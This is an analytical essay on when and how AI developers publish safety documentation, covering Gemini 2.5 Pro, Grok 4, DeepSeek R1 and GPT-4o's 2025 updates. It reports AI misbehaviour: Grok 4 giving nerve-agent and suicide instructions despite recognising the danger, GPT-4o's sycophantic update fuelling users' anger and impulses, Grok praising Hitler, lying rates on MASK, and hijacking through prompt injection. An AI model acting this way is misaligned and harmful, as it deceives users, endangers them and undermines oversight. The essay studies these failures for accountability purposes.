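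The AI research results changed the most. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning tasks that take a human expert several hours. One passage in the May card reports that the model reached roughly 10% to 30% of expert performance, while the summary table in the same card, recalculated with METR's method, gives an average score of 0.73, where 1 matches a good human solution. In the June report, the model's best runs score between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions. Google still considered its alert threshold unmet because it had set the threshold above human performance, reasoning that short, self-contained tasks favor AI systems.

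The documents are consistent with Bankston's suspicion that Google lacked results on severe risks when it released the model, but they do not confirm it. In its April 2 statement, Google mentioned two kinds of pre-release test, development evaluations and assurance evaluations (checks by staff outside the model team), but not the Framework. In the April card, it listed Framework evaluations among those held "prior to release". In the May card, it dropped that phrase and moved the Framework tests to their own section, where it wrote that its tests of *Gemini 2.0* had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. The edit may be innocent, since the May card also had to cover a newer version, but it fits a sequence in which Google relied on the older model's results at launch and ran the full set on the new one around or after that date. As far as Google's tests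 can show, its prediction about Gemini 2.5 was correct, but users in March had no way of knowing that it was a prediction.

Information on outside testing also came late. Google's spokesperson did not answer Fortune's question about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, and the card did not mention outside testers until April 28. In June, Google reported that it had paid civil-society and commercial groups, which it did not name, to test the model for several weeks. They focused on the version released on May 6 and did not test the one that Google declared finished.

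### OpenAI's deep research

A few weeks before Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI had also released a product before its system card. It released deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web at length and writes up what it finds, to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan on February 2, 2025. It published the system card 23 days later, on February 25, as it opened the tool to its cheaper paid plans. The gap was one day longer than Google's.

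OpenAI did not call deep research experimental, and neither Fortune nor Transformer reports a public reason for the delay. OpenAI gave Transformer some information about the safety tests on request, which suggests that it had done at least some testing but had not published it. A private answer is better than none, but other readers cannot check it.

Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to everybody 18 days before publishing a card for it, so it could not argue, as OpenAI could have, that the first weeks were a limited release and the card arrived with the full one.

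### Label, numbers, price or misuse

The April 16 card was early or late depending on what counts as a launch.

| What makes a release a launch | Launch date of Gemini 2.5 Pro | The April 16 card was |
|---|---|---|
| The developer declares the model finished | June 17 | 62 days early |
| Anyone can use it free | March 29 | 18 days late |
| Developers can pay for heavy use | April 4 | 12 days late |
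| A stranger could misuse it | March 25 | 22 days late |

If the label determines when a model launches, the developer can choose the launch date. Google called the model "experimental" in March and "preview" in April, but Willison found the two on sale side by side with the same version date, 03-25, in their names, and The Decoder expected them to perform equally well. VentureBeat's *Gemini 2.5 Pro is now available without limits* described the paid preview as the first experimental Google model with billing and higher limits. General availability was also a change of label. *Gemini 2.5* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025) announced the June 17 release with "no changes from the 06-05 preview".

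If a release labeled experimental doesn't count as a launch, Gemini 2.0 Pro never launched, even though developers used it before Google replaced it with Gemini 2.5. It has no card on Google DeepMind's list, and a footnote identifies it only as an experimental model. Some of its scores on dangerous capabilities came out in May 2025, as a baseline for its successor.

The "experimental" label means that the model may change or disappear, which matters to a business deciding whether to build on it. For such a business, general availability is a sensible date for the full report. That reasoning does not extend to the people a cyberattack would hurt, because the label does not change what an attacker can do with the model.

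The amount of use a model allows matters for some harms, but no obvious threshold turns a release into a launch. For some purposes, one skilled attacker with a free account is enough, while a fraudster who wants to send a million messages needs volume. Paid access to Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the limits substantially. SiliconANGLE's *Google makes its reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in public preview* (2025) reports that free developers had been limited to 25 requests a day, and that paying ones could now send up to 2,000 a minute with no daily cap. That is 2.88 million a day, more than 100,000 times as many. Most customers got much less. Willison lists 1,000 requests a day for those who had just started paying, and the top rate only for those who had spent $1,000.

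The argument for using **price** as the test is that selling a product implies standing behind it. But Gemini Advanced subscribers were paying for a plan that included the model from its first day, so this test can also give March 25 as the launch date. A company could also avoid the test by giving a model away, as Google did with the experimental version, though in return Google could use free users' data to improve its products.

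The last of the four, **misuse**, is the best, because the main reason to publish before or at release is that people outside the company then start to bear the risk. Taken literally, though, it is too broad, since anyone with access could misuse a model, including a contractor testing it for the developer.

Google's handling of Deep Think, a slower and more powerful mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, shows where to draw the line between testing and launch. Google's *Gemini 2.5*, a post from its developer conference in May 2025, announced Deep Think as experimental. Access was then limited to "trusted testers", according to Klu's *Google Gemini 2.5*, a software vendor's summary. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated August 1, the day the mode reached paying subscribers. Hardly anyone complained about the ten weeks without a card, and there was little reason to, because Google had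 picked the testers and could cut them off, and they were helping to produce the evidence that a card would report.

A release counts as a launch, then, when people the developer has not picked can sign up and use the model. By that rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro launched on March 25 and deep research on February 2, because anyone willing to pay could use them, and developers could use Gemini without paying. The rule is harder to apply when the developer vets users but approves a large group. Anthropic published a full system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 although only approved customers can use it, which is more than the rule requires.

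A developer that wants the public to test a model could publish a short card on the first day, mark it as provisional, and list the tests still to run. Google might argue that an experimental release is a form of testing, because ordinary users find problems that a few specialists miss, and Kavukcuoglu's post did ask for feedback. But people who agree to take part in a trial are normally told the known risks beforehand, and the users of March 2025 were not. The April card, despite its gaps, would have been enough for that purpose if Google had published it on March 25 with a plain statement about the Framework tests.

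### Google's record since

Google has published cards faster since then, and it no longer seems to delay them when a model is labeled a preview. Gemini 3 Pro came out as a preview on November 18, 2025, and Google DeepMind's list gives that day as the latest update to its card, so the card was available by launch day. The same holds for Gemini 3 Flash, which came out on December 17, 2025, the date on its card.

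The list supports a slightly weaker conclusion for Gemini 3.5 and Gemini 4. The Gemini 3.5 Flash card was last updated on May 19, 2026, and the Gemini 4 Argon card on October 13, 2026. Each card therefore existed by that date and was on time unless outsiders could use the model earlier. Because the list gives only the latest date, it cannot show that a card was late. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gives only June 27, 2025, so the 22-day gap does not appear.

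The contents have improved as well. Google wrote a separate document on severe risks, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page now directs readers to such reports for full results and to the model cards for a summary. The cyber warning of 2025 now appears regularly. In the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, quoted by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, Google states that this model, like Gemini 3 Pro, reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. This time customers could read the warning in the card before Google declared the model finished.

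When Gemini 3 came out, Google still had not named its outside testers, a gap left over from 2025. Mowshowitz, reviewing the model's card and safety report, could not see why. He accepted that the testers' detailed findings might take longer, but thought that known testers should be able to confirm the basic facts on the day of release.

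## Testing a model and publishing the tests: Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 on the night of July 9, 2025. Musk called it smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines, and xAI claimed the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very advanced problems. Users got access immediately, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*. xAI published no system card that night and gave no reason. The reasons OpenAI gave for GPT-4.1 (not a frontier model) and Google gave for Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) don't fit Grok 4. xAI published the card 42 days later, on August 20.

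In the meantime, critics accused xAI of three separate failings, which were not testing Grok 4, releasing it without safeguards, and not disclosing whatever it knew. A developer *tests* a model by measuring what it can do and how it behaves. It *acts* on the results by retraining the model, adding filters, or delaying or canceling the release. It *publishes* the results by letting outsiders see them.

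### The launch and the critics

The day before the launch, an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said the bot had been "too eager to please", but he and his team did not mention the episode in their hour-long launch video.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He wrote that there was no system card and no information about safety tests or dangerous-capability evaluations, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. He also reported that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless". He acknowledged problems at Google and OpenAI, but said that they at least did something to assess safety before release and documented their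 findings, while "xAI does not". Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* collects these comments.

Marks had evidence that xAI had documented nothing, but xAI could still have run tests. He allowed for this in another post, where he wondered which evaluations xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Fortune asked xAI whether a system card existed or would be published, and that the company did not answer.

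According to the summary at the top of Nolan's article, xAI claimed to have evaluated the model internally. The article's only source for this is a post on X by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI. Hendrycks wrote that it was "false" that xAI had done no "dangerous capability evals". He did not name the tests or give results. As an adviser he was in a position to know, but xAI's press office never confirmed the claim.

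Barak and Marks worked for competitors, and Barak wrote that he had hesitated to post for that reason. Their employers stood to gain if customers thought xAI careless, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a card three months earlier. That is a reason to discount their adjectives and their flattering comparisons with other companies, but not their main factual claim, because anyone could check that there was no card. Willison, an independent developer, made the same complaint and argued that xAI would have to do much better if it wanted other companies to build on Grok. Hendrycks had an interest too, and outsiders could not check his claim.

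### What users found before the card

An anonymous first-time poster on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, tested Grok 4 on July 10 and 11. The post, *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), describes simple requests that included at most a weak excuse, such as "for educational purposes". Grok 4 gave detailed instructions for making two nerve agents and fentanyl. It also helped with growing plague bacteria, wrote propaganda calling for mass murder, and answered a vaguely worded request for attention with a method of suicide. Summaries of its reasoning often showed that it had recognized a request as dangerous or illegal before it complied.

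The author tested the model alone, did not check whether the instructions would work, and conceded that the nuclear weapon plan was not very actionable. But a few examples are enough to show that a model lacks a basic refusal. On July 15 the author added that xAI had begun blocking some queries with simple keyword filters, which did not stop any of the methods in the post.

Commenters disagreed about how much this mattered. One argued that refusals have almost nothing to do with whether AI could one day escape human control, which depends on how capable it is, and that a company is not negligent for skipping "safety theater". Another replied, after the August card, that xAI was now relying on these safeguards to prevent misuse of Grok 4 for chemical and biological weapons, so if they did not work, xAI had failed at something it was trying to do.

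Some other surprises came from Grok 4's ability to search the web. If a user asked for its surname, it searched for one and sometimes found the "MechaHitler" meme. If a user asked what it thought, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. xAI fixed both problems by changing the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. Another user gave the model simulated email access and found that it reported apparent wrongdoing to the government in every run of one setup, the highest rate of any model in that test. *Grok 4 Various Things*, a review from that July, covers these findings and expresses relief that xAI had not patched the problems before launch, because the public got to see them as warning signs.

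That is a fair point about public knowledge, though xAI could have warned the public in a card. During the same weeks, xAI announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense and said that any federal agency could now buy its products. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had similar defense deals. A defense official may have seen xAI's test results privately, but an ordinary business deciding whether to use Grok 4 had only users' posts to go on.

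### What xAI disclosed in August

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is seven pages long, plus references. The table compares its main results with those for Grok Code Fast 1, a cheaper coding model that xAI released about a week later with its own card (2025). The Grok 4 figures are for the version that xAI sells to developers.

| Test | A higher score means the model | Grok 4 | Grok Code Fast 1 |
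|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Lies more often under pressure | 43% | 71.9% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in more to a user's wrong suggestion | 7% | Not tested |
| Political bias, 0 to 1 | Treats two sides of a question more unequally | 0.36 | Not tested |
| AgentHarm | Carries out more harmful multistep tasks | 14% | 17.0% |
| AgentDojo | Falls for more attempts to hijack it | 2% | 26.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (experts: 22.1%) | Is better at solving problems in virology experiments | 60% | 28.7% |
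| BioLP-bench (experts: 38.4%) | Finds more mistakes in laboratory protocols | 47% | 19.9% |
| CyBench | Solves more hacking challenges | 43% | 22.5% |

**Dishonesty.** MASK has 1,000 questions. Testers ask each one in a setting that rewards lying, then ask it neutrally to find out what the model believes, and compare the answers. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The score is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and contradicts it. Grok 4 scored 43%. The other 57% includes refusals, evasions and questions on which it has no settled belief, as well as honest answers. Grok 2, an older model, lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on 14%.

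xAI's main remedy was to tell the model in the system prompt to be honest. It reported that this "sharply reduces" deception and political bias, but it published only the scores with the instruction in place. Readers therefore cannot tell how much Grok 4 lied without it, or how much depends on one paragraph of instructions.

**Sycophancy.** Anthropic designed this test, which measures how far a model's accuracy falls when the user suggests a wrong answer, for example that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. A 7% change is small, but the test uses questions with correct answers, so it would not have detected Grok 4 looking up Musk's views on political questions.

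xAI's political test comes closer. It pairs questions such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse, and another model scores each pair 0 for no difference in tone, 0.5 for some, or 1 for a significant difference. If each pair got one score, an average of 0.36 means that Grok 4 showed at least some bias on between 36% and 72% of the pairs.

xAI named biology as the area of highest concern, because Grok 4 scored far above human experts on both laboratory tests. In the consumer app it reached 71% on the virology test. This was the card's most important finding, and the public could use the model for six weeks before learning of it. xAI relied on filters to stop people from misusing the model's biological knowledge. It ran no nuclear or radiological tests, reasoning that governments restrict the relevant information and control the materials.

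The card does not show whether Hendrycks was right, because xAI reported results for the versions "now available to our customers" without saying when it ran the tests. In the Grok Code Fast 1 card, by contrast, xAI wrote that it had tested the model "prior to release". Hendrycks's claim is plausible, because the biology and hacking tests are ready-made benchmarks that a company can run quickly, and he co-wrote both MASK and the virology test. But dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model can do with its safeguards off. Even if xAI had run all of them in June, the results would not have shown that Grok 4 would explain nerve agents to anyone who asked.

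On safeguards, xAI reported that Grok 4 answered 0% of several thousand harmful queries, and about 1% at most when the testers added jailbreaks. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reports that about a week after the card appeared, the model still answered a plain request for how to synthesize the nerve agent sarin. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, suggested that xAI's test set might be unrealistic. The card's description of the test set supports his suggestion, because xAI built the set from queries "demonstrating clear intent" to commit a crime, which a plain request for a recipe does not show. Soon afterward the model began to refuse the sarin request.

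Stein-Perlman also noticed that xAI had silently edited the card on August 21 or 22 without changing its date. The first version credited the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, with testing the model. xAI removed the institute's name but kept the conclusion that "third-party testing" had found Grok 4's hacking skills to be below a human professional's. Stein-Perlman did not know why xAI removed the name, and the change may have an innocent explanation, but readers of the edited card could not tell who had done the testing.

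### The framework and the coding model

xAI also missed a deadline of its own. In February 2025 xAI (2025) published a draft safety framework and promised an updated version "within three months", which meant by about May 10. The final version came out on August 20, the same day as the Grok 4 card and more than three months late. The draft covered only future models "not currently in development", so if xAI had already started on Grok 4 in February, the model launched under no xAI safety framework at all.

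Under its final framework, xAI (2025) can release a model only if the model lies on fewer than half of the MASK questions and answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Grok 4 met the first condition by seven percentage points. xAI published the limit and the score on the same day, so it probably knew the score when it chose the limit. The company committed to very little about publishing test results, saying that it "may publish" them and may redact them. It also counted monitoring Grok's public conversations on X as a way to find risks, which means it would find some of them after release.

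Grok Code Fast 1 broke the first condition about a week later, with a score of 71.9%. xAI did not mention the limit in the card. It suggested that the high rate might come partly from safety training that teaches the model to answer anything without clear criminal intent. It also argued that the result raised no serious concerns because it did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. Stein-Perlman objected that the framework has no exception for a model's purpose or abilities. xAI had also noted in the card that the model could serve as a general-purpose chat model. The Information reported the violation in late September, the same week California's governor signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies.

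The limit may have been of little use. Stein-Perlman considers MASK nearly irrelevant to catastrophic risk, since a model with hidden goals would behave well on a test it recognized, and he thinks a limit of 50% would be far too high. The hijacking result in the same card, which xAI described as "robustness", looks like a more practical problem because a coding agent reads files and runs code that strangers may have written. Attackers took over Grok Code Fast 1 in 26.9% of attempts, about 13 times the rate for Grok 4.

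Still, xAI's disclosure was better for Grok Code Fast 1 than for Grok 4. xAI tested Grok Code Fast 1 before release and published a failing score. It did not act on the result, or at least did not delay the release over it, but because the score was public, Stein-Perlman could point out that the company had ignored its own rule. When Grok 4 came out in July, outsiders could not have made that criticism because they had no score to compare with a limit.

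Mowshowitz called the Grok 4 card "better late than never" in *AI #131 Part 2*, and xAI has continued to publish cards. In November, xAI reported in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that it now trained the model to be honest. For its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), it used a modified version of MASK, so readers cannot safely compare the result with Grok 4's or with the original limit. xAI still fell from fourth place to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices.

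### Models that nobody can recall

When users found a problem in Grok 4, xAI could respond within days because every request ran through its own service. A developer that lets people download a model's weights gives up that control. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release their main models this way.

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. The launch paper explained how DeepSeek had trained the model but contained no safety test results. It mentioned safety training only in passing, as a reason the model refused some factual questions. The results came about eight months later, in the peer-reviewed version that Nature published in September. DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate, comparable to a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and higher when R1 was used with its separate system for screening conversations. People who download R1 do not get that system and would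 have to build their own.

Barak therefore gave DeepSeek too much credit in July 2025 when he named it among the companies that customarily publish cards. He also joked that R1, though easy to jailbreak, at least sometimes needed a jailbreak.

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2 on July 11, two days after the Grok 4 launch, and Mowshowitz called the model excellent in *AI #125*. Later that month, Moonshot published a technical report with a short safety section, for which it had sent harmful requests, some disguised, to K2 and several other Chinese models. The delay was much shorter than DeepSeek's. But the tests measured how often K2 refuses, and Moonshot did not report how much K2 could help someone make a weapon once it complied. The second measurement matters more for a downloadable model because users can train the refusals away.

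*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* explains that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began to say their best models might have dangerous biology skills, so their case for safety came to depend on blocking misuse through their own services and preventing theft of the weights. A developer that publishes its weights has neither protection, so it can act on alarming test results only before release. xAI could still have added filters to Grok 4 after a late report, but DeepSeek could do nothing about the copies of R1 that people already had.

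There are two reasons to worry less. First, Stein-Perlman points out that a model adds to the risk of misuse only if it is more helpful than the models people can already download or easily misuse. Many open releases probably add no risk, but a developer has to test its model to know. Second, when a developer publishes no tests, outsiders can run their own on a downloadable model with the safeguards removed. Nobody outside xAI could do that to Grok 4 without the company's help. But outside testers can start only once the model is released to everyone, and a good test of biology or hacking skills may take them weeks.

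## When an update needs documentation: GPT-4o's personality changes

A developer can change a model that runs on its own service from week to week under the same name, which it can't do with a model people have downloaded. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model from May 2024 until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025, and OpenAI updated it at least six times in its first year. The sixth update made the model flatter users so much that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI describes its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches", but it did not treat these updates as launches.

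### How a model changes under one name

Most of GPT-4o's updates came from further training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. Staff start from a pre-trained base model and train it on ideal answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Changing the weight of one signal can change the model's character. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately, combines them into one model and evaluates that model before release.

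A developer can change a model's system prompt, the instructions that users normally do not see, without retraining the model. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told PolitiFact (2025) that a single sentence in the system prompt can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds. In May 2025, OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt so that the model would reliably start its image tool when a user wanted a picture. In January 2026, it edited GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the model more conversational.

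Routing changes which model answers. In October 2025, OpenAI explained that ChatGPT was sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a different model from the one the user had selected. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record a less visible change in July 2026, when the company replaced the model that takes over after a user reaches the GPT-5.5 Instant limit. The replacement does not appear in the model menu because it is only a fallback.

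Finally, some model names point to whichever version is newest. In August 2024, OpenAI offered developers both "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", a fixed version, and "chatgpt-4o-latest", which followed the model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat (2024) reported that OpenAI's Michelle Pokrass generally recommended the dated version for software. Willison called "chatgpt-4o-latest" risky to build on because the model behind it tended to change without warning. Its successor, "chat-latest", works the same way, and OpenAI warns in its developer *Changelog* that it will update the model regularly.

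One name can cover two versions at once. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, it limited the new version to ChatGPT's ordinary chat and did not change the tools for longer work and coding, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). A reader of a system card for "GPT-5.6 Sol" has to know which version it describes.

### GPT-4o from launch to withdrawal

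OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) until August 8, nearly three months later. The card concentrates on speech. More than 100 outside testers worked on successive versions of the model from early March to late June, so testing continued after GPT-4o had reached ChatGPT.

In the same week as the card, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-4o into ChatGPT without announcing it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI confirms that yes, ChatGPT really did get a secret upgrade* (2024) recounts that one of the site's reporters noticed that the answers felt different and wrote about a "secret update". OpenAI confirmed the change on August 12. According to Digital Trends' *There's something strange about the latest update to ChatGPT* (2024), the company stressed that this was an improvement and "not a new frontier model", but did not specify what had improved. VentureBeat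 first reported, based on a user's post, that the new model reasoned step by step, and corrected the article after OpenAI denied it.

OpenAI gave a reason for its vagueness. It would have liked to describe the differences exactly, it wrote, but how to measure and communicate changes in behavior was still a research problem. That was probably true, and it also meant that the company was shipping changes it could not fully describe. The later notes were more specific:

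| Date of note | What OpenAI said had changed | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| August 12, 2024 | Users tended to prefer the new version | No particular change named |
| September 3, 2024 | Use of uploaded files, memory | Two sentences |
| November 20, 2024 | Writing, use of uploaded files | Three sentences |
| January 29, 2025 | Newer training data, images, mathematics and science, more emoji | Four headings, no scores |
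| March 27, 2025 | Coding, following instructions, grasping what a user means | Three headings, no scores |
| April 25, 2025 | Memory, science and mathematics, "subtle changes" to how it responds | Three sentences |
| April 29, 2025 | Withdrawal of the April 25 update | A reason, with links to two longer posts |

None of the first six notes mentions a safety test. This omission matters most for the January update, which extended the model's training data from November 2023 to June 2024. The system card gives October 2023 as the end of the text and voice data, so the update made that part of the card out of date. A model trained on newer text may, for example, know about newer software flaws, but readers could not tell whether OpenAI had repeated any of the card's tests.

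In March, OpenAI also promised developers a dated version of the improved model "in the coming weeks". Its current retirement list, which gives January 14, 2027 as the end date for GPT-4o, has two dated versions of the main model, both from 2024. If OpenAI released a dated version of the March model, it is not on that list. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, and the model name that followed ChatGPT's version was due to be withdrawn three days later, according to VentureBeat.

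### The update of April 2025

The April update went out to users on Thursday the 24th and Friday the 25th. The updated model flattered people, but OpenAI was more concerned that it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

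OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" but welcomed OpenAI's longer account of May 2, which he compared to a good report on a service outage. According to that second account, several changes that had each looked beneficial may have made the model sycophantic when combined. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

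The update went through OpenAI's review. It did well on the automated tests OpenAI uses to estimate how useful a model is, including tests of behavior. It also did well in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. It used its tests for false statements and deception mainly to track progress, not to block a launch.

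OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec discourages it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favorable metrics instead and released the update.

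OpenAI said little about the update in public because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle". That judgment is hard to defend in hindsight, but a system card in the usual format would probably not have helped much, because OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy. A list of the tests it did run might still have been useful, since an outside researcher could have asked why sycophancy was missing. A sentence on the expert testers' doubts would have been even more useful, because the first users would have known to watch for the problem.

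In the May 2 post, OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat deception, false statements, and problems with personality or reliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only a tester's impression. On documentation, it promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to explain known limitations when announcing incremental updates.

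### What the release notes have said since

OpenAI has mostly kept its promise to announce updates, though not always in time. The first lapse came about four weeks later, when it released a version of its o4-mini model intended to improve the length of answers. The model release notes have no entry for that release. Anyone relying on them learned of the update only on June 6, 2025, less than a week after the release, when OpenAI reported that it was withdrawing the version because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content.

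Another gap concerned how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI cut this time at two of the model's levels and, by mistake, at a third. It made a further small cut on February 3. It disclosed these changes on February 4, 25 days after the first cuts, when it restored the third level. OpenAI described such adjustments as routine. They matter to readers of system cards because a model's scores on dangerous capabilities may depend on how long it thinks.

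OpenAI has kept the second promise less well. It kept that promise on June 7, 2025, when it listed "known limitations" of a voice upgrade, including lower audio quality with some voices and rare unintended sounds that resemble advertisements or gibberish. But its notes on changes to ChatGPT's everyday models in February, March, May, June and August 2026 list improvements in tone, layout or accuracy and no known weaknesses. In March, for instance, it announced fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". GPT-5.5 Instant has a system card, which gives readers a baseline, but OpenAI did not say in its May or June notes on that model whether it had repeated the card's tests on the new version.

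Some announcements now include numbers, which is some progress. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI reported for the August 2026 update that Sol's answers to financial, medical and legal questions contained a factual error 68% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant's. But the figure is relative, like Google's first safety scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and comes without either model's error rate.

Readers also have to know which page to check. A copy of OpenAI's model release notes, revised after August 18, 2026, omits the updates of June 24 and August 6, which appear in the separate ChatGPT release notes. The developer changelog lists both, but only as new versions behind the name "chat-latest". The changelog is better kept than it was in March 2025, when Willison found no entry for that month's GPT-4o update.

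The changelog also records that OpenAI fixed a bug on September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to developers. The bug had made both models worse at understanding images, and OpenAI recommended that customers whose work involved images rerun their own tests. This may be the most useful kind of changelog note. The same advice would apply to any system card test run on the faulty version.

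### Grok's prompts

GPT-4o's April update involved training and a review, whereas xAI twice changed Grok's behavior drastically in 2025 with a few lines of text. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, somebody changed the system prompt of the Grok account on X to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated matters, such as business software. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI said the change was unauthorized and had bypassed its review of prompt changes, but did not name the person responsible. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February.

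xAI's response went further than OpenAI's in one respect. It began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review and comment on every change. It also promised tighter checks on employees and round-the-clock monitoring.

The next failure came less than two months later. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update to the code behind the Grok account restored old instructions, and xAI left it running for 16 hours. The update led Grok to praise Hitler on the eve of the Grok 4 launch. By experimenting with the instructions, xAI traced the behavior to a few lines. One told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to echo extremists. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the full explanation.

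In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that the first of those lines appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each one automatically as it went into use. Manual publication works for changes that a company makes on purpose. When Grok 4 began to look up Musk's opinions that same month, xAI posted the corrected prompt, with a new line telling the model to rely on its own analysis. But of the two changes that did the harm, one bypassed review and the other was an accident in the code, so staff were unlikely to publish either by hand.

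xAI may also have stopped updating the list. Its code now appears on GitHub under the name SpaceXAI, and as of September 2026 the collection of prompts there had last changed on November 18, 2025. xAI has released new models since then, so either their prompts have not changed or, more likely, the company has stopped posting them.

Few other developers publish their system prompts. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found published prompts from only xAI and Anthropic among eight companies, and none from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or three Chinese developers. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024 and logs changes to them. The published text omits descriptions of the tools Claude can use, and the practice does not extend to Anthropic's API.

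### When does an update make a new model?

OpenAI wrote on the web page for its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) that it thoroughly evaluates "new models" before deploying them. Such a statement protects users only if someone decides which updates count as new models. California's SB 53 raises a similar question because it covers "substantially modified" models. There are at least four ways to decide, and the table applies them to the April update, Grok's July accident and the harmless edit that made GPT-4o start its image tool.

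| Does the update count as new by... | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, July 2025 | GPT-4o's image instruction, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added computing? | Probably not | No, it needed no training | No, it needed no training |
| Measured capability? | Probably not, but OpenAI published no scores | No sign of it | No |
| Measured behavior? | Yes, given a test for flattery | Yes | Barely |
| Number of users affected? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

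**Added computing** is easy to check from a company's records. OpenAI has not disclosed how much it used for the April update, but further training of this kind usually takes a small fraction of the computing used to build the original model. Even a little training can change a model a great deal, as Betley's team found when it fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed code. A threshold low enough to catch such changes would catch almost every update but still miss a new system prompt.

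OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is based on measured capability, which is a sensible test for weapons and cyberattacks. In April, OpenAI advertised that GPT-4o had improved at solving science and mathematics problems, but nothing suggests that the model came near the framework's thresholds. The harm came from how it responded to people who confided in it, and those responses can get worse while a model's benchmark scores rise.

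**Measured behavior** is the criterion that best fits the April update, but OpenAI did measure behavior and found no problem, so the criterion depends on good tests. Even an established test for sycophancy might have missed part of the change. The one xAI later ran on Grok 4 uses questions with correct answers, and there is often no correct answer when a model encourages someone's anger or impulses. Behavior also changes a little with every update, so a developer needs to decide beforehand how large a difference counts. Otherwise, even removing teasing phrases would require a public safety report.

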